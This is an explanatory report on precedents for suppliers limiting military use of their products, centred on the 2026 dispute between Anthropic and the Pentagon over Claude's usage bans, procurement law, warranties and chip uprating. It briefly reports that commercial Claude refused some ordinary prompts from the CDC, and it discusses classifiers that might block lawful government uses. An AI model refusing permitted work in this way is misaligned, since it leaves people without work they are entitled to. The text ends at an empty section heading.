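# Precedents for supplier-imposed limits on the military use of technology

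## What counts as a supplier's limit on military use?

A supplier-imposed limit is a restriction on how a buyer may use a product, set by the supplier rather than by the buyer's own law or orders. Armed forces buy most of their equipment from companies or other governments, and the sale often comes with such limits. An engine maker's warranty may cover the engine only below a certain temperature, a software firm may license a program only for certain tasks, and a government may sell missiles on the condition that the buyer does not transfer them to anyone else.

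In February 2026, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly fought over such a limit. The Pentagon told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon under a different statute, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of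 Anthropic* (2026).

The lawsuits raise the more general questions of whether a company that sells to a military may rule out particular uses of its product, and whether any company has done so before.

### The two claims

Anthropic's defenders answered that suppliers routinely restrict how their products are used. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls such restrictions "extremely common". A seller may limit a product to certain countries or industries, or keep it from children, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another seller. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors restrict the government's use of their products "all the time". In TechNet's *Consent Amici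 Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), trade associations whose members include Pentagon contractors also told the appeals court that their members sell to the government on commercial terms, much as Anthropic did.

The Pentagon answered that no arms maker tells a military how to fight. CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a meeting on 24 February. Hegseth said that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses the planes it buys, and that the same should go for Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a democratic argument in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use*, saying that Congress and the president make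 the rules on surveillance and no single company gets to add its own. Jerry McGinn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gave a more practical reason in Bond and Brumfiel's (2026) NPR report, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. He said contractors don't usually get to set uses because the parties would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract.

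The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different things. Chatham House was discussing the terms on commercial technology, while Hegseth was discussing a weapon and the choice of its missions. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford thought the Pentagon's threats were out of all proportion but accepted the principle that a supplier like Raytheon doesn't pick the targets for its missiles. He also pointed out that Boeing's flight control software is certified to specific tolerances. Even the plane in Hegseth's example therefore comes with limits, but they concern what it can withstand, and the air force still decides where to fly it.

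Anthropic conceded much of the Pentagon's claim. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. By his account, the company wanted to rule out two categories of use in advance and have no say in anything else. Michael gave a different account in a declaration to the court. He described a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. Michael's concern is still reasonable, because a company that considers exceptions on request could end up approving or refusing a particular operation.

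### What the term leaves out

Three other kinds of restriction can stop a military from using a product in some way, and none of them is a supplier-imposed limit.

An export ban does not count as a supplier's limit, because a state imposes it on its own sellers. It keeps the product from the buyer altogether, and the company that obeys it has made no choice about use. If the state instead allows the sale on a condition that the buyer must keep, that condition does count, because the state is then acting as a supplier. The laws of war do not count either, because they bind every armed force regardless of what it bought or who made it, and no manufacturer can waive them.

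The buyer's own rules also restrict military use. The Pentagon has a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and American statutes such as the Posse Comitatus Act restrict what the military may do in domestic law enforcement. Michael relied on rules of this kind when he argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary. They differ from a supplier's limits because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive and Congress can amend a statute without asking any supplier.

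Contract wording can make it unclear whether a limit comes from the supplier or from the law. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal and published some of the wording. It permits "all lawful purposes" and addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly by citing existing law and policy. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that this gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses, which is the right Anthropic wanted. Restating the law does still let OpenAI treat an unlawful use as a breach of contract. OpenAI also maintained that the contract keeps the rules as they stood at signing, even if the law changes. If so, the clause would become a real supplier-imposed limit if the law later loosened. Tillipman found only limited support for OpenAI's claim in the published text, chiefly that it cites Directive 3000.09 by its date.

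Asking how a customer uses a technology is also not a limit on its use. One grievance against Anthropic was that it had reportedly asked how American forces used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that she could see why a supplier insisting on its own rules would cause trouble, but asking what the customer is trying to do with a technology that fails unpredictably seemed different to her.

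### The instruments

Suppliers have six main ways of limiting use.

The mildest limit is the warranty envelope, the range of conditions the manufacturer's warranty covers. If a truck engine is rated for air temperatures up to 50°C, an army can still drive the truck in hotter weather, but it has to pay for the repair if the engine seizes.

A licence term is a condition on the right to use something, usually software. One type, which AI companies call an acceptable use policy, lists permitted and forbidden uses and becomes part of the contract. Anthropic's usage policy is an example. The version that covered Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

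Some products are services that the supplier continues to control after the sale. OpenAI described its Pentagon arrangement this way, saying that its models run only in the cloud and that it retains full discretion over its safety stack, meaning the classifiers, monitoring and access controls around the model. A supplier with this control can tighten or loosen a limit while the customer is using the product.

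An end-use clause is a buyer's promise to use a product only for stated purposes, or not to pass it on without the supplier's consent. A government selling artillery shells might require the buyer to fire them only in self-defence and to get its permission before giving any to a third country.

A built-in lock stops the product from performing a forbidden task. The clearest example in the court record comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the agency. The refusals arose because the product was designed for the general public, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get around them.

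Finally, a supplier can refuse to supply. Google did this in 2018, when it pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work. Refusal is a limit on use only in a loose sense, because it withholds the technology instead of setting terms for its use. It belongs here because suppliers often rely on the possibility of refusal to enforce the other five kinds of limit.

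### Three distinctions

Past cases differ in who set the limit, in what enforced it and in what it was for.

The supplier may be a company, or it may be a state selling or transferring arms. The difference matters because much of the Pentagon's argument concerns accountability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argued that those most accountable to the American people, not corporations seeking profit, should define the terms of war. A foreign government isn't accountable to the American people either, but it is accountable to someone, and militaries are used to bargaining with governments. A case in which an army accepted another state's conditions therefore shows that armies will accept outside limits, but not that they will accept them from a company.

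To enforce a limit, a supplier can rely on the customer's promise, on technical controls or on withdrawing the product. Anthropic had only the Pentagon's promise. In February, Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cited one source who said Anthropic had enough visibility to be confident the Pentagon was keeping it, and another who doubted that. The court record has since established that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model, had no technical means of enforcing the policy, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. OpenAI's position looks almost like the reverse, with permissive wording and, by its own account, a good deal of technical control. Tillipman noted the irony that the Pentagon objected to one company constraining its use of AI, then signed with another that may be better placed to do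 so. Whether OpenAI is better placed depends on unpublished terms, particularly on whether the Pentagon can override a classifier that blocks a lawful use.

Withdrawal is the bluntest of these limits, and its effect depends on timing. A company that declines a contract at the outset leaves the customer free to look elsewhere, while one that withdraws later disrupts work already under way. When Google quit Maven, Wildeford writes, analysts lost tools they had been promised and programmes had to start again. Thayer drew the same distinction, arguing that a company may turn down the government's business but shouldn't become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto. The situation in February 2026 gives his argument some support. Claude was then the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively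 disruptive. Chatham House's advice to find another seller was sound in principle but hard to follow for at least a few months. However, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor, which suggests that he did not mean to use its dependence as leverage.

A supplier may limit military use to keep its product in conditions where it works, or to protect its revenue. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify or upgrade their AI systems. A contractor that withholds those rights can keep the upgrade work for itself. A supplier may also set limits to comply with the law or, if it is a state, to serve its foreign policy. Some limits have an ethical purpose, as Google's departure from Maven did for the employees who demanded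 it.

In practice, limits often mix these purposes, as Anthropic's did. Amodei gave the Pentagon a reliability reason when he said the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The company also gave ethical reasons, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

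### Why a warranty is a weak precedent for a ban

In the truck engine example, an army that runs the engine at 55°C breaks no promise and needs no permission, but it can't charge the manufacturer for any damage. Such a limit shifts risk from the supplier to the buyer without restricting use. Anthropic's bans do restrict use. The Pentagon would be in breach if it used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, even if it had accepted every risk in writing. Warranties are therefore weak evidence that a supplier may forbid a lawful use, however common they are. One test for any past case is whether the buyer could have gone ahead simply by agreeing to bear the consequences.

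Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons is hard to classify because Amodei defended it by saying that Claude was not reliable enough, a concern that suppliers usually address in a warranty. An engine maker with that concern would disclaim responsibility and let the customer take the risk. There is a decent argument for going further with a weapon, because the risk also falls on people other than the customer. Axios raised the case of an autonomous system that takes down dangerous drone swarms almost instantly but has a small probability of firing on a civilian flight. The passengers never agreed to that risk, and dividing it between Anthropic and the Pentagon would not protect them.

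The Pentagon replies that weighing such risks is the military's job. Michael has maintained that law and policy already bar the uses Anthropic was worried about. If so, the ban would be unnecessary but would do no harm. But he also gave DefenseScoop the example of a hypersonic missile launched from China, with 90 seconds to shoot it down and humans perhaps too slow to react. If the law allows an autonomous response in that case, a warranty would let the commander use the system and answer for the result, whereas under a ban the Pentagon would first need Anthropic's agreement.

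## What does procurement law let a supplier forbid?

American procurement law gives suppliers no general right to restrict how the government uses their products, but it doesn't stop them from seeking restrictions. What a supplier can forbid depends mostly on how the government buys. If an agency buys an AI model as ordinary commercial software, the developer's own terms usually come with it. If the Pentagon negotiates a special agreement for the same model, the terms are whatever the two sides agree on.

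### Who writes the terms

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 covers commercial products, and Tillipman calls it the most common route for buying AI. Under the current text, the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must take commercial software under the licence the company customarily offers the public, so far as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement has nearly the same rule, in *227.7202-1 Policy*. The supplier therefore drafts the initial licence terms, including the acceptable use policy, and the agency normally can't make the supplier give up rights without its agreement.

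The exception for federal law excludes a fair number of ordinary licence terms. The software vendor AccessAgility hosts a NASA purchasing programme's list of common terms that agencies can't accept. A typical one is an open-ended promise to cover the supplier's legal losses, because officials may not commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. A ban on surveillance doesn't seem to conflict with federal law, since no law requires an agency to use every product for every lawful purpose.

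The exception for the government's needs is more useful to the Pentagon. An agency can decide that a licence ruling out certain missions doesn't meet its needs, then ask for different terms or buy something else. But it can't accept the licence and ignore the ban. Under the older rule, *12.212 Computer software*, the government "shall have only those rights" in the licence attached to the contract. The overhaul changed "shall" to "should", which may give a contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) slightly more room to argue. Both versions require the licence to be in an addendum to the contract, so a policy that a supplier only posts on its website may not bind the agency.

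Agencies can also order through General Services Administration (GSA) schedules, which are master contracts that GSA negotiates for the whole government. An agency that orders this way inherits GSA's terms. If GSA accepted a supplier's acceptable use policy, the agency generally can't override it, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology. GSA and the supplier would have to change it. The overhaul makes GSA's wording more important, because it directs agencies to existing government-wide contracts first if these meet their needs.

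GSA tried to use that position in its March 2026 draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Industry objected, and the June redraft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

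The final clause took effect on 19 October and still favours the buyer. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. A supplier's ban on a particular use could still apply if the clause doesn't address that use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently expects suppliers to have guardrails.

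Under Part 15 of the FAR, which covers negotiated contracts, the agency usually drafts the terms it wants and bargains over them with the bidders. This gives it more freedom to demand broad usage rights than it has under Part 12. But the process is slow, and Tillipman writes that agencies often avoid it for AI.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Either side can propose terms on how the technology may be used, and after signing, neither can change them alone unless the agreement allows it. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. His memo was an order to the Pentagon's own negotiators, so a supplier with a signed agreement could still refuse the new wording, at the risk of losing the business.

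### How far does Tillipman's argument reach?

Tillipman is right that contractors restrict government use "all the time", a point she made in response to commentators who treated Anthropic's demands as new in federal contracting. If the government's own rules make the supplier's customary licence the starting point, a supplier does nothing improper by insisting on it.

But common restrictions in commercial software mostly protect the supplier's intellectual property and revenue. A licence may limit how many people can use a program, or forbid the agency to copy it or share it with another contractor. These terms do bar lawful uses. If an agency has a licence for 500 users, only the contract stops a 501st employee from logging in. The Pentagon routinely accepts such limits, so it can't reasonably object to every limit that goes beyond the law.

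A limit on the number of users differs from a ban on a purpose because an agency can pay to raise it. The Pentagon couldn't have paid Anthropic to permit mass surveillance of Americans. Tillipman gives no example of a supplier enforcing a ban on a purpose against the military. She doesn't need one to show that such bans are permissible, but her argument is much weaker as evidence that they are normal.

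Part 12 does give AI developers one advantage. The rule is based on the licence that a company customarily offers the public, and AI companies commonly publish lists of forbidden uses. A developer that applies the same ban to every customer can therefore present it as an ordinary commercial term. An agency that wants terms that conflict with customary practice may need a waiver, which can be challenged in court, according to the Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024). This advantage does not extend to a ban drafted only for the Pentagon.

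In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) is pessimistic about what happens after a contract is signed. She argues that enforcement depends in practice on whatever technical controls the developer still has once the model is deployed, because the government is a very unusual customer.

### The government's powers as a buyer

The government can end almost any contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done everything right. It pays for the work done so far and some of the costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Suppliers rarely have a matching right. An agency that comes to dislike a term restricting use can therefore end the contract. This power doesn't let it keep the contract and drop the term, though the threat of termination may have much the same effect on a supplier that depends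 on the contract.

Under most non-commercial contracts, the government can also order changes within the general scope of the work. The supplier has to carry them out and argue about the price afterwards. If a company were building a model to an agency's specification, an order to remove a classifier might well count as such a change. An order to delete a licence term would be harder to justify, because the power covers the work, not every term of the contract.

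Commercial contracts are an exception to the government's usual power to change a contract unilaterally. Their standard clause, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), allows changes only by written agreement of both parties. SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions*, a summary updated in April 2026, gives the same rule. The Public Contracting Institute slides describe it as the only changes clause in the FAR that gives the government no unilateral power. A supplier with a commercial contract under FAR Part 12 can therefore refuse to drop its ban partway through the contract.

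A supplier usually can't stop work over a breach of the ban, though. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure for disputes under FAR contracts, and the standard clauses require the supplier to keep performing until a dispute is resolved. There is good reason for this, since a military can't have a contractor stop work in the middle of an operation because the two sides read a sentence differently. But the rule may have a gap. The commercial clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which procurement lawyers distinguish from disputes "relating to" it, a group that can include claims for breach. A supplier could argue that misuse of its product belongs in the second group and that it may therefore stop work. For weapons and other vital work, the Pentagon uses a broader clause that covers both groups.

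A supplier that wins a dispute usually receives money. Courts don't generally order the government to honour a contract, so a supplier is unlikely to get an injunction against a forbidden use. Tillipman describes the process as after-the-fact, with a decision coming months or years after the use in question.

A supplier also has to consider its future business. In September, an appeals court ruled against Anthropic, reading the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act broadly. That reading could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

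### What can the Defense Production Act compel?

All of these powers apply only if the supplier agreed to sell. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and has to keep renewing, can apply even if the supplier refused.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

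Title VII, which contains the Act's general provisions, lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. It also protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Title VII could help the Pentagon find out how a model's restrictions work, but the government would have to use Title I to order a company to supply the model.

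The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, but no court has decided whether the Act can force a supplier to change its terms or its product. The supplier's best argument is that Title I only requires it to fill the government's orders before other customers' orders. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained to drop its restrictions is a product it has never sold.

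The government would point out that the Act lets the president allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. It could also read "terms of sale" to mean things like price and delivery, not a list of forbidden missions. Some past uses of the Act also support the government's position. In the 1960s, the government used it to buy the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies, and the military prescribed the formula. In 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors, a car maker, produce ventilators.

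Neither case settles much about what a supplier can forbid, because the suppliers didn't try to forbid a use in either one. The chemical companies already made herbicides of that type, and General Motors was already arranging to build ventilators when the order came. The Agent Orange companies did sue later, but to recover from the government what they had spent on veterans' claims, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996.

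Retraining seems harder to compel, because the company would have to create a new product, possibly with engineers who object to it. Handing over an existing model on looser terms would require much less of the company, but demanding this conflicts with the rule on terms of sale, unless the government rewrites the rule or relies on its allocation power instead.

### A disputed use, followed for two years

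Suppose a company sells an agency a model for searching foreign shipping records, on the condition that nobody uses it to profile Americans. The company's support staff notice questions suggesting that analysts are running it on location data about US residents. The agency's lawyers think this use is legal and that the condition doesn't cover it.

A company that suspects an agency of breaching a standard commercial contract can immediately write to the contracting officer, ask what is happening and demand that the agency stop. It probably can't switch the model off, because GSA's standard terms for commercial suppliers have long required the company to pursue its claim under the Disputes Act and keep performing in the meantime. If the company stops anyway and a judge later finds that the breach wasn't serious enough to excuse it, the agency can terminate the contract for default and bill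 the company for the extra cost of a replacement.

A company that moved quickly will have filed a formal claim within a month. It can ask for money or for a ruling on what the condition means. The claim goes to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the company is accusing. The officer has 60 days to decide or, if the claim is for more than $100,000, to name a date for deciding. The analysts may still be using the model while the company waits.

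If the contracting officer rejects the claim in writing, the company has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It can also do either if the officer never answers. It may still be waiting for a judgment two years after it first complained. If it wins, it gets damages or a declaration that the agency broke the contract. The damages could be small, because the usual measure for exceeding a software licence is the price of a bigger licence, and this company would never have sold one. The contract may also expire before the judgment, and declining to renew it may do more for the company than the lawsuit.

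The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, so what a company can do at the start of a dispute depends on what it negotiated. A company with a right to suspend service can cut the agency off immediately if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can do little with that right if the model is on the agency's network and the agency won't cooperate. If the agreement doesn't mention disputes, no standard clause requires the company to keep working during one, but stopping is still risky under ordinary contract law.

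After a month, the two sides are probably working through the procedure they wrote down, which may just be a series of meetings between increasingly senior people. After two years, the agreement may be over. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, for example, was to last only two years. The company could try to sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims, though it might first have to show that its agreement is the sort of contract whose disputes the court can hear.

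Some developers have no contract with the agency. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks partly through the software company Palantir, and Tillipman points out that a separate commercial agreement may govern the developer's rights in such an arrangement. The developer would normally have to take any complaint to the intermediary, which also wants to keep the agency satisfied as a customer.

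## How do warranties and rated operating limits restrict use?

A supplier that can't get a court to stop a particular use can still refuse to cover that use under warranty. As with the truck engine rated for 50°C, a buyer who exceeds the warranty's limits may keep using the product but loses the right to a free repair or replacement.

Under the current *TI Terms of Sale*, Texas Instruments, a large American chip maker, warrants for 12 months that a chip will match its published specifications. If a chip doesn't, the company will repair it, replace it or credit the price, unless the buyer misused it. The buyer assumes all risk from putting the chip into its own products, even where a failure could kill someone. If somebody sues Texas Instruments over such a product, the buyer must cover the company's losses, even if the company's own negligence was partly to blame. These terms determine who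 pays when something goes wrong but let the buyer decide what to build.

A product can usually go somewhat beyond its rated operating limits before it breaks. Electronics Cooling, an engineering magazine, explains that chip makers publish two sets of limits. Within the "recommended operating conditions", the maker guarantees the chip's electrical performance. Beyond the "absolute maximum ratings", the chip may suffer physical damage. Between the two, the maker doesn't guarantee performance, but the chip will often survive. Philips told customers that a chip taken up to its maximum ratings and brought back would work normally and last just as long. Motorola had concerns about chips that stayed between the two sets of limits for long periods.

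### The weapon warranty law of 1984

Congress once required warranties on American weapons. After years of reports about weapons that broke down or couldn't do what they were built to do, it wanted contractors to pay for the failures. Critics called its first version of the law unworkable, and in October 1984 Congress passed a revision, 10 U.S.C. 2403. The revised law covered any weapon system that cost more than $100,000 per unit or more than $10 million in total. The main contractor had to guarantee that the weapon matched the design in the contract, had no defects in materials or workmanship on delivery, and met the essential performance requirements.

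The government and contractors negotiated the details of each warranty, and contractors had an incentive to keep the coverage narrow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described the results in *Weapons Acquisition* (1996). Some warranties took effect only after an agreed number of failures. Under a 1987 contract for a rocket launcher, the army had to repair the first four failures on each launcher itself, and units filed only about one claim per launcher. Other warranties covered only defects that recurred across a fleet, and the government had to prove the pattern. The army's tank command had never won a claim under a warranty of this type.

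Contractors also disputed warranty claims because of how the military had treated the weapon. Mechanics might have thrown away the broken part, or moved it from the aircraft it came in. A contractor could also object that the crew had operated the weapon outside the performance parameters it was designed for. That objection was the closest these warranties came to limiting use, and it affected only who paid for the repair.

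GAO estimated that the armed services spent about $271 million a year on warranties. It applied the average warranty price in the contracts it reviewed, 0.87% of contract value, to the Pentagon's average yearly awards. On the only eight contracts for which it had both prices and claims, the government had paid $94 million and recovered $5 million, or about five cents per dollar. The claims data were incomplete, but even if the F-16 fighter programme's highest projection had come true, the return would have been only about 13 cents. An army review found that 36 expired missile warranties had cost $27.9 million and covered $12.5 million in repairs, a better return but still a large loss.

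Military units in effect gave up warranty cover rather than change how they worked. A mechanic's first job was to get equipment back into service, so mechanics often took good parts from one aircraft to fix another, even though this could void the warranty. They also filed few claims, because the forms were slow to fill in and the warranty required them to keep broken parts.

Programme offices needed an assistant secretary's approval to skip the warranty. The F-16 office waited 11 months for one refusal and eight months for another. It then bought a warranty guaranteeing 90% mission reliability, although the aircraft had already achieved 97.2%.

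GAO recommended repeal, which the Pentagon had wanted since 1992. GAO's main argument was that the government is rich enough to absorb its own losses. The government is also usually a weapon's only buyer, so a contractor can't spread the cost of a warranty over other customers and charges the Pentagon for all of it. Congress repealed the law on 18 November 1997, according to the U.S. Code. The Pentagon had lobbied for years for permission to buy weapons without warranties, which suggests that losing one doesn't worry it much.

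### How do militaries use chips beyond their ratings?

The warranty law applied to the main contractors. Their weapons also contained commercial electronics, whose makers set their own limits, usually on temperature. Makers traditionally rated commercial chips for 0 to 70°C, industrial ones for -40 to 85°C and military ones for -55 to 125°C.

In 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the Pentagon to make commercial parts its first choice. Meanwhile, chip makers were leaving the military market, which had become small compared with the market for computers and phones. Equipment makers increasingly had to choose between an expensive, scarce military chip and a commercial one that wasn't rated for military conditions. Many used the commercial chip outside its rated temperature range, a practice called uprating.

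Suppose a radar needs a chip that works at 80°C, and the only suitable one is rated to only 70°C. Under guidance from the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the equipment maker should first establish what temperature the chip will face and what it has to do there, then measure how its electrical behaviour changes with temperature. The chip may still perform well enough at 80°C, but more likely the equipment maker will have to run it more slowly or at lower power, or cool it with a heat sink, air or liquid. Even then, the chip mustn't exceed its maximum voltage, current or internal temperature, and the finished radar has to meet all its safety and performance requirements.

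A related practice, upscreening, is to test commercial chips and accept those that pass. Wilson (1999) reports in *Industry, government weigh in on COTS upscreening issue* that a study for the Pentagon's standardisation office found the practice common in military aircraft and weapons. Chip makers and nearly all the military commands that used the equipment opposed it. The Naval Surface Warfare Center recommended never allowing it.

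The makers' objections were partly technical. Keller's *IC makers shield themselves from COTS parts liability* reports that National Semiconductor warned its customers by letter that testing chips after delivery could damage them or leave hidden faults. The company said it did "not authorize" use beyond the limits on its data sheets, and that such use voided all warranties. Analog Devices was more worried about lawsuits. John Hartman, one of its managers, said that if an aircraft fell on a playground, lawyers would pursue the suppliers all the way down to the chip maker. He wanted responsibility to rest with the companies that chose to use parts in applications "for which they are not designed".

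Chip makers knew their products best, but some also sold an expensive alternative to uprating, the practice of qualifying chips for use outside their rated limits. *An Uprateability Risk Assessment Methodology* (Mishra, 2005) describes a range of tougher plastic chips that makers introduced in 2002 and promoted as a substitute for uprating, at a much higher price. Commercial and military grades also often differed little physically. Electronics Cooling cites a 1990 Intel data book stating that the company made no distinction between commercial and military products when fabricating the silicon. The military versions differed mainly in extra inspection, testing and finishing.

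In *A brief history of COTS and MIL-SPEC parts, risk and reliability*, NASA safety engineer Jesse Leitner (2024) calls the claim that commercial parts aren't designed for military use a "mantra" left over from the old temperature ranges. He argues that by about 2000 the commercial label no longer implied a particular range, and many commercial parts met or exceeded the military one. He advises ignoring the label, reading the data sheet and staying well within its limits, so he isn't defending uprating.

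The aviation industry seems to have settled on a cautious position on uprating. *Process management for avionics* (2018), a technical report from the international standards body IEC, treats it as a controlled exception for cases where no reasonable alternative exists.

NAVSEA's guidance makes the equipment manufacturer responsible for an uprated part, not the chip maker or the government. So when a contractor puts a chip rated to 70°C into a radar that reaches 80°C, the contractor has to make the radar work. The chip maker may not know its chip is being used this way. Joe Chapman of Texas Instruments told Keller that his company wouldn't sell lower-grade chips to a customer it knew to be misusing them, but that the customer could buy them from a distributor.

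### Boyle and the duty to warn

Contracts can divide the cost of a failure between companies, but the crew's families haven't signed them and may sue. The leading U.S. case on such suits is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

David Boyle was the copilot of a Marine Corps helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983. He survived the impact but couldn't get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award, holding that a defence for military contractors protected Sikorsky. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, adopted the same conditions for the defence but rejected the appeals court's reasons for it. It sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether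 a reasonable jury could have found for the father.

The Court held that a contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

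This is the government contractor defence. The Court reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that this judgment belongs to the government. If juries could hold contractors liable for following the government's choice, contractors would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The third condition exists because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a danger to protect its contract.

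A supplier that wants the defence's protection has to disclose what it knows about a design's dangers, and the government then decides whether to go ahead. If the government orders the dangerous design anyway, the supplier can build it without being liable for that choice. The warning is a condition of the defence and not a free-standing duty.

This division favours the Pentagon's position on supplier limits, because the supplier's knowledge entitles it to be heard but not to block the government's choice. Still, the decision doesn't oblige anyone to build what the government wants. The Court assumed that a contractor facing liability might "decline to manufacture the design specified by the Government". Although the Court was predicting how businesses behave rather than ruling on a right to refuse, it treated refusal as an ordinary option.

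The defence is more limited for commercial products. The Court said that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. The maker of a standard chip would probably also have trouble using the defence, because the government didn't choose the chip's design. This may be one reason chip makers put so much effort into disclaimers and into getting buyers to promise to cover the makers' losses.

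Justice William Brennan, dissenting, doubted that the government really decides, since its approval might be a rubber stamp from an official who never noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. His objection is strong where the supplier has missed the danger too. The supplier only has to report the dangers it knows about, so a design with a flaw that neither side has found can meet all three conditions, and the injured person gets nothing from the manufacturer.

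In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the defence. A soldier wounded in a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan had sued the contractor that employed the bomber, alleging negligence. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* quotes the Court as saying that, unless a statute provides otherwise, contractors ordinarily have a constitutional defence only when they are sued over exactly what the government requested.

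### "This will not work reliably" and "you may not do this"

Some suppliers' wording falls between a warning and a ban. National Semiconductor's "not authorize" sounds like a prohibition, but the consequence named in its letter was the loss of the warranty. Texas Instruments used similar wording in a 2007 version of its terms, under which its products were "not authorized" for safety-critical uses such as life support. Chapman's threat to stop selling was stronger, but he admitted that it was easy to get around.

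One way to tell a warning from a ban is to ask whether good test results would answer the supplier's objection. A warning that a product will not work reliably is a claim the buyer can test. If an equipment maker runs a batch of chips at 80°C for a year without trouble, it has a good answer to the chip maker's technical objection, even if it never gets the warranty back. A ban is a condition of the sale and applies whatever the tests show. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was a ban in this sense, because tests showing that Claude was reliable enough would not have lifted it.

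## What have software licences and withheld technical data prevented?

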